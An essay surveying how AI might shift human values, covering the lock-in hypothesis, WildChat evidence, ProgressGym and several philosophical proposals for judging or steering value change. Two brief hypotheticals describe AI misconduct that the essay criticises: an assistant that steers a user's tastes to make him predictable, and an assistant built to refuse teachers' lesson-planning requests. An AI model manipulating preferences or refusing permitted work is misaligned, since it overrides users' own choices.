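*Lock-in* is a state in which values or institutions have become very hard to change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that people and AI could produce it by learning from each other's opinions. In the paper's model, an AI and a number of people estimate the same unknown quantity, each using their own noisy evidence. The AI and the people also learn from each other's beliefs. The people treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it earlier. They therefore count their own opinions twice, pass the inflated confidence back to the AI, and count it again in the next round.

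Whether this does lasting damage depends on one expression:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

- N − 1 is the number of people, since the AI is the remaining member of the group.
- λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person.
- λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 1 means treating another's belief as being as reliable as it claims to be, and 0 means ignoring it.

The product is roughly the factor by which old confidence grows each time it passes from the people to the AI and back. If the product is 1 or less, new evidence eventually outweighs the old confidence and everyone reaches the right answer. If it is more than 1, the group becomes more and more certain of an answer that depends on chance events early on, and with probability 1 it never settles on the truth.

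With 100 people, the threshold is a trust of 0.1 in each direction, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, but it is weak only if the weight the AI gives each person stays the same as the number of people grows. If the AI divided a total weight of 1 among them, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the expression would reduce to λ₂. Lock-in would then occur only if people trusted the AI more than its stated confidence warranted. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to shrink as a group grows.

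The model also concerns questions with a true answer. Many moral questions may not have one. A group can't lock in a false belief about those questions, but it could still become unreasonably sure of whatever view happened to be common early on.

They then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion on a topic from an internet debating forum. Another copy played a trusted authority, but it learned its views from the other 100. On all four topics, the group drifted to one extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This illustrates how lock-in might happen, but it is little evidence about real people, because the simulated people were language models that had been told how much to trust the authority.

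The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on ideas about morality, politics and religion. They expected variety to fall over time, and to start falling faster whenever the site switched to a newer version of a model, trained on more recent human data.

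Variety in these value-laden ideas fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The results around switches to new versions fitted the hypothesis better. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches in the data, though other measures gave mixed results for one of them. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of a new version was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two.

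New versions also differ in what they do well, so people may have brought them different tasks. A narrower range of topics in people's messages doesn't prove they hold a narrower range of values. Qiu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and say they don't know what caused the drops.

AI could also create a feedback loop through the options it gives people, even if nobody trusted its opinions. Suppose the company trains its next assistant on ratings from teachers who now score delegation at 8 and planning at 2. The new assistant will probably offer to plan lessons from the first day, even for young teachers who would have scored delegation at 3 and planning at 5. Some of those teachers may never plan enough lessons to find out whether they enjoy it.

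### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, since doing nothing always passes its test. They regard influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable, and ask how to limit it. They assume that people form preferences through interaction, including with tools, and that preferences change over time and have layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. For instance, the teacher may want Sunday evening off, aim to give good lessons, see herself as someone who takes trouble over them, and value education.

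Their model tracks a person's beliefs separately from their preferences, whereas Carroll and colleagues put both into θ, so it can distinguish verdict change from value change. If the teacher delegates because she has found that her pupils learn just as much from the assistant's plans, her beliefs have changed. If she delegates because she no longer cares about planning for its own sake, her preferences have changed. The model also separates what the AI does from how its designers set up the interaction, so that a company can't blame an algorithm for its designers' choices.

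The system then tries to improve the person's well-being over a whole course of events, τ, subject to five limits:

- Inner coherence: conflict between the layers must not build up too far, or Σ γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh. D_coh measures the conflict in situation s_t, and γ can give distant conflict less weight.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back, the person must not regret too much, or D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl, where θ_T is their final state.
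- Bounded influence: Σ Δ_θ(t) ≤ B, and Δ_θ(t) stays below δ_max at every step. Δ_θ(t) is the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

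Reflective endorsement alone would let the first teacher's assistant make its offer, since she is content at the end. Bounded influence might prevent it. If distance is the sum of the changes in her two scores, it is 3 + 5 = 8 in each of the last nine years, or 72 in total. A limit of 50 would forbid the offer, but a limit of 100 would allow it. Kanwal and Tran don't say how to set the limit. They also don't specify a baseline, though for educational software they suggest a comparison with a human tutor.

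The running total counts a lasting change again every year. A child who learned to love reading from an AI tutor would use up some of the budget each year for life, and would eventually exceed any fixed limit. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit how fast preferences change, but as written it limits their distance from the baseline, so it treats slow and sudden changes of the same size alike.

They present the model as a sketch and have not tested it. Of the five limits, empowerment is the most directly relevant to influence through options, and it is the only one for which they give no formula. An assistant that followed it might leave the teacher one lesson a week to plan herself, so that she could still return to the work if she wanted to.

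## Ways of judging and steering the change

Someone still has to decide which changes in people's values an AI system should allow, encourage or prevent. Philosophers and computer scientists have made at least seven proposals. One way to test a proposal is to imagine an AI adviser following it during one of the historical changes and work out what advice it would have given people.

### Holding to present values, or following them

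A developer who wanted to stick to present values would find out what people care about now, train the system on the results, and hold every later version to the same standard. A government could similarly write the standard into law. But finding out what people care about is difficult. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that attempts to align AI tend to treat people's preferences as their values. A preference may reflect only a passing taste or a lack of alternatives.

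Suppose white southern leaders had consulted such an adviser from 1790 onwards, and it had learned from them that slavery was a necessary evil. When Calhoun called slavery "a positive good" in 1837, the adviser would still have called it an evil. That would have been a useful correction at a time when cotton gave planters a reason to think otherwise. But the adviser would also have kept calling slavery necessary, whatever happened in the West Indies after emancipation. A developer has to adopt this policy before knowing whether the changes it blocks would be for the better or the worse.

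The opposite policy is to collect fresh ratings every year and retrain the system to match them. Under this policy, an adviser on housework in the decades when washing machines spread would have been trained on the answers housewives approved of. As they came to expect cleaner clothes, it would have recommended a little more washing each year. Its raters would have been pleased every time, but its advice would have helped use up the hours the machines had saved, whether or not women wanted to spend them that way. Averaging the ratings over twenty years would have slowed this process without changing its direction.

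### What people would want on reflection

A developer can also aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought harder. In a modest version, raters would hear the arguments on both sides and use an assistant for a month before judging it. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a far more ambitious version, called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and act on those wishes where they agreed. He meant this as a starting point rather than a permanent rule.

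Aristotle's Athens is a hard test, because Aristotle reflected on slavery and still defended it. If Pleasants is right, he lacked any experience of a society that ran without slaves. An adviser that helped him think longer about what he already knew might well have led him back to the same opinion. Some of his contemporaries concluded that slavery was unjust, so the options people know don't completely limit the conclusions they can reach. But those critics persuaded few others.

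The adviser could have told Aristotle how a city of wage workers functions. That might have shaken his belief that masters needed slaves, though not his belief that slavery was good for the slaves. But the adviser would then be choosing which options he imagines. If it had described a profitable cotton plantation first, he might have become more confident that he was right. Reflection can take people beyond the options they have known only if someone accurately describes other options, and no one knows enough to do that for technologies that haven't been invented.

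Some experiences also change the person who has them. In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses becoming a parent. A woman can't fully imagine parenthood before she has a child, and afterward she may no longer care about the things she would have cared about without one. Neither the childless woman nor the mother she could become is simply a better-informed version of the other, so telling an AI to follow her informed preferences doesn't settle which of the two it should follow.

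### Judging how a change comes about

A developer might avoid ranking people's old and new values by judging only the process that led from one to the other. In *Premise one*, part of a series of posts, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that people's values have to be able to change. People aren't born with a view on every situation they will meet, so they must sometimes form new values. They may replace a value, add one, or refine one they already have, as when a woman who thought honesty meant not saying false things comes to think it also forbids misleading people with true ones.

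*Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, a later post in the series, treats a change as illegitimate if something seriously impedes the person's ability to determine it for themselves and to correct its course. A man who takes a class in the hope of learning to love poetry directs the change himself and can drop out. He has much less control over what happens to him if his feed slowly fills with angry videos because anger keeps him watching. A workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, gives developers a duty not to cause illegitimate changes and a duty not to prevent legitimate ones. A video site could try to meet both by showing each user how their recommendations had shifted over six months and letting them undo the shift.

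The post on illegitimate change also warns about systems that try to predict what people want. An assistant can improve its predictions by learning more about someone's tastes or by making those tastes simpler. If it steers a man towards burgers and fries until he never asks for anything else, it can predict his order every time. A commenter objects that systems don't always gain by making people predictable. Clickbait, for example, can win a click now but make a user harder to predict later. The commenter adds that even a completely well-meaning company would have a problem, because nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate.

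By this test, the newer morality about premarital sex has a better origin than the older one. A woman who chose to take the pill in 1972, and whose view of premarital sex changed afterwards, largely directed that change and could have stopped it. A girl whose parents taught her shame in 1900 had little say and would have found the feeling hard to unlearn. But most of what children learn about right and wrong, including that they shouldn't hit each other, fails the test in the same way.

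The test also works poorly for changes that nobody chose as a whole. Women who objected to contraception and abortion lost the promise of marriage because of other women's decisions, though no one had manipulated them. Each woman who used contraception could have stopped, but neither she nor the women who refused it could have restored the old expectation of marriage. An adviser that checked one user at a time would have found nothing wrong.

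### Roles and agreed norms

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues conclude in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target, partly because they change in so many ways. The table applies their list of changes to the teacher who used to plan her own lessons.

| How preferences change | Example | Is the new preference better informed? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | She finds that her pupils learn just as much from the assistant's plans | Yes |
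| Reflection | She thinks about her week and realises that she values free evenings more | Usually |
| Volition | She goes back to planning by hand in order to enjoy it again | Not necessarily |
| Drift | She gradually stops caring about planning | No |
| Adaptation | Her school stops giving her time to plan, and she stops wanting it | No |
| Transformation | She has a child, and work matters less to her | No |

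An assistant can reasonably follow a change in a person's preference that comes from learning or reflection. If the change has another cause, the new preference is no better informed than the old one, so the assistant can't choose between them on that basis.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align a system with the standards of its role. For a general assistant, that means acting as a good assistant would. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what people want. When someone faces options that are hard to compare, it helps them understand the choice and leaves the decision to them. It lets their values grow without manipulating them, and it refuses to help them harm others. Current practice is already somewhat similar, because companies often ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than whether they personally like it.

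The people a system affects should then agree on its standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer agreement to adding up everyone's preferences, because the total may hide a serious complaint. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the writers could reasonably demand a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that any company would build an AI that served all of humanity impartially, because companies answer to investors and governments. They think "a tyranny of creator values" is more likely.

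The abolition of slavery in 1833 looks like a negotiated settlement of this kind. Ministers, planters and abolitionists all had some influence on the terms, which gave compensation to the owners and "apprenticeship" to the freed people, who had no part in the negotiations. A requirement that everyone affected consent would have ruled out apprenticeship, and slavery itself before that. But it would have done so only because it counts the enslaved as parties to the agreement, which slaveholders denied. Before people can agree on norms, someone has to decide who takes part, and people today disagree about whether anyone should speak for animals or future generations.

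Developers also can't simply copy the norms of human jobs. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites research showing that people don't always judge an AI system and a human the same way. For instance, parents might forgive a tired teacher for losing her temper but not accept the same behaviour from an AI tutor.

### Leaving hard choices to people

In *Human in the Loop!*, the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices and bring people into them. In a hard choice, neither option is better and they aren't equally good, but they can still be compared. Chang calls such options "on a par". Someone choosing between medicine and architecture may be in this position. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for architects would make architecture the better choice, but often it doesn't. Chang argues that tossing a coin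 is never an appropriate response to how such options compare, although it may be if the options are equal or can't be compared.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to rank applicants for a nursing job, and the two best are a nurse with long experience and one who speaks the patients' languages. Most systems would pick one or call it a tie. Under the proposal, the system tells the hiring committee that the choice is hard. If the committee decides that languages matter most to this hospital, the system gives language skills more weight in future. The hospital's values still change, but as a result of the committee's decision. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project to build such tools using simplified "toy" models.

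Mechanical ventilators are a favourable historical case. If doctors had asked an AI adviser what to do with patients on ventilators whose brains had stopped working, it would have referred the question back to people, and a Harvard committee did take it up in 1968.

But many moral mistakes didn't feel like hard choices to the people who made them. A planter in 1850 might have asked only where his slaves would produce the most cotton, and an adviser that used his criteria would have found no conflict to flag. The proposal helps when values people already recognise conflict, but it helps much less with values they ignore.

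Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents built to find the best balance among several goals can't detect when two options are hard to compare. Wang also argues that asking a human isn't enough in many settings. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and 1 in 50 is hard. At ten minutes each, people would need more than 33 hours to review those 200 decisions. Staff would soon be under pressure to approve whatever the system suggested.

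### Modelling nine centuries of change

If moral change follows patterns, AI might learn them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train language models that stand in for people of each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They measured each model's values on 19 dimensions and devised three tests for other AI systems:

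- Follow: match the values of each century as it arrives.
- Predict: match the values of later centuries, using only evidence from earlier ones.
- Coevolve: influence the stand-ins, which now learn from the AI's answers, so that their values end up close to those of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues added the second and third tests because they think merely following values tends to reinforce the status quo. They compared a system that retrains on the latest preferences with one that projects the trend forward. The main projection method, according to the paper's formula, extends the trend in a straight line for two centuries. If 80% of judgements favour a practice in one century and 60% do in the next, it predicts 40% for the century after that and 20% for the following one.

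The table gives each method's best score under RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), two common ways of training on preferences. Unlike RLHF, DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. Higher scores are better, and scores on different tests aren't comparable.

| Test | RLHF, following | RLHF, projecting | DPO, following | DPO, projecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 4.3 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
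| Predict | 23.3 | 29.5 | 31.7 | 30.1 |
| Coevolve | 38.6 | Failed | 36.7 | 39.0 |

Each method won three of the six comparisons. In the failed run, training damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. If the printed formula is right, a simpler version of projection repeats the latest judgements, so it should score the same as following. On the Predict test with RLHF, it scored 5.1 against 23.3 in one setup and 27.2 against 16.8 in another. Such large gaps between methods that should be identical suggest that much of the variation in the table comes from accidents of training.

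The language models are also doubtful substitutes for people in the past. They started as Llama 3 models, which had already been trained on a lot of modern text, and their historical sources are overwhelmingly in English. Qiu and colleagues report that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

Slavery shows why a trend can mislead even when the data are good. Slavery and serfdom had largely disappeared from England by 1600, so someone extending the trend would have predicted a future without them. English colonists then built slave societies in the Caribbean. Someone extending the trend in 1800, after two centuries of growth, would have predicted still more slavery, but Parliament soon abolished the slave trade. An adviser would have needed to know what was changing people's options, such as the profits from sugar, as well as how their views were changing.

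The Coevolve test's scoring also treats the latest century as the furthest point of progress. An AI would score well for talking seventeenth-century colonists out of slavery, but it would lose marks for being right about something people still get wrong today.

### Preparing for changes nobody can predict

Developers and governments can take some practical steps without settling which proposal is best. One is to work out in advance how a technology might change people's morals. *Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) argues that planners should consider only realistic possibilities, meaning changes that nothing known rules out and that some evidence supports, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. This excludes Danaher's example of a world where people value only the pleasure of scratching their knees. A world where families feel less obliged to visit elderly relatives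 who have AI companions would qualify, because the companion gives them an excuse not to visit.

Hopster also recommends focusing on possibilities that would do serious harm instead of estimating how likely every future is. He takes this advice from climate science, where planners need to know about realistic disasters even if nobody can say how probable they are. Planners can then work backwards from a future they want and look for steps that would make it more likely.

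A technomoral scenario turns such a possibility into a story. It might start in a care home where residents' children visit on Sundays. The home buys AI companions, visits become rarer, and one daughter complains that her mother hasn't spoken to a person all week. The staff must then decide whether the home owes its residents human company. A home that writes this story before buying the companions can put a minimum number of human visits in its contract.

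Van de Poel doubts that anyone can foresee such changes reliably, so he also favours monitoring what a technology does and designing it so that people can adjust it later. An AI companion might have a setting for how often it suggests calling a relative, which the home could raise if visits fell. This flexibility is also a risk, because a company could lower the same setting to keep residents talking to the machine.

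Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022) suggest in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* that a technology disrupts morality when people no longer know which values apply or how to apply them. They examined the pill, brain death and the early pregnancy test, which in the late 1970s let women learn without a doctor whether they were pregnant. Surveys about AI could therefore ask people both what their moral opinions are and how sure they are of them. Such surveys would detect uncertainty among university teachers about whether they have to disclose their own use of AI, long before the teachers agreed on a rule.

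Confusion is a useful warning, but its absence doesn't show that nothing is wrong. Nickel and colleagues point out that people can move from one moral routine to another as smoothly as someone getting used to a new city. The teacher who drifts away from planning lessons never feels uncertain. A technology can also unsettle people before anyone uses it, as the prospect of choosing a child's traits does.

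### Releasing slowly and keeping a way back

A staged release would make it easier to detect changes in moral views that might otherwise go unnoticed. A government could give AI assistants to the schools in twenty randomly chosen towns two years before the rest. Choosing whole towns would partly solve the baseline problem, because teachers without an assistant would mostly work among others without one. Researchers could ask teachers in both groups the same questions about their work each year. However, two years is a short time for values to change, and the towns that wait might miss out on benefits. The delay would achieve little unless the government was prepared to stop the release if the results were bad.

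People also need to be able to refuse a new option, so the old one has to stay usable, not just legal. Suppose a bank branch costs £100,000 a year to run and serves 10,000 customers, or £10 per customer. If 9,000 of them switch to an app, the cost rises to £100 for each remaining customer, and the bank has a strong reason to close the branch, even though none of the 9,000 meant to take it away from the others. Someone has to pay to keep such options open, through higher prices, taxes or rules that bind every provider.

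For AI, schools could offer supervised exams so that students who don't use chatbots can prove what they know. Employers could give staff time to practise skills they now leave to an AI assistant. These measures would also preserve evidence of what people value, because people reveal more about their values when they can still go back, as the village that returned to thatch did. But keeping an old option available makes sense only if it doesn't seriously harm anyone else, so no government should have kept slavery available in case planters changed their minds.

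### The objection to steering

Many people will object that whoever steers other people's values will impose their own. A developer who thinks teachers ought to plan their own lessons may build an assistant that refuses to do it for them, even though teachers are adults who know their own jobs. The Comstock Law gives good reason for suspicion. The politicians who passed it also believed that they were protecting the nation's morals from a new technology, and for decades the law made it harder for women to avoid pregnancy.

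Consulting the public may not remove the problem. MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises an argument by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that, where people reasonably disagree about morality, none of three leading methods gives an AI system's answers political legitimacy. The methods are crowdsourcing opinions, RLHF, and constitutional AI, in which a company trains a system on written principles. If Schuster and Kilov are right, the methods that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see as steps towards agreed norms still fall well short of agreement.

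The best reply is that choosing which options to build already steers people. If a company makes an assistant that writes whole lesson plans instead of one that comments on a teacher's draft, it affects what teachers will come to enjoy and value, whether or not it means to. Bashir makes the related point that designers have often built some values into a system by the time people ask whose values it should reflect. A company that promises not to steer will still influence its users through whatever it finds cheapest or most profitable to build.

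This reply shows that developers can't avoid steering, but it doesn't justify any particular way of steering. An assistant that offers to write a plan and accepts a refusal leaves teachers more say than one trained to persuade them. Several companies with different products also leave teachers more choice than a single company with a theory of good teaching, unless the products all steer them in the same direction. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a matter of governance, and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up in the process. An assistant that suits a head teacher who wants polished plans may deprive a new teacher of the chance to learn how to write them, and the company that sells it has little reason to consult her.
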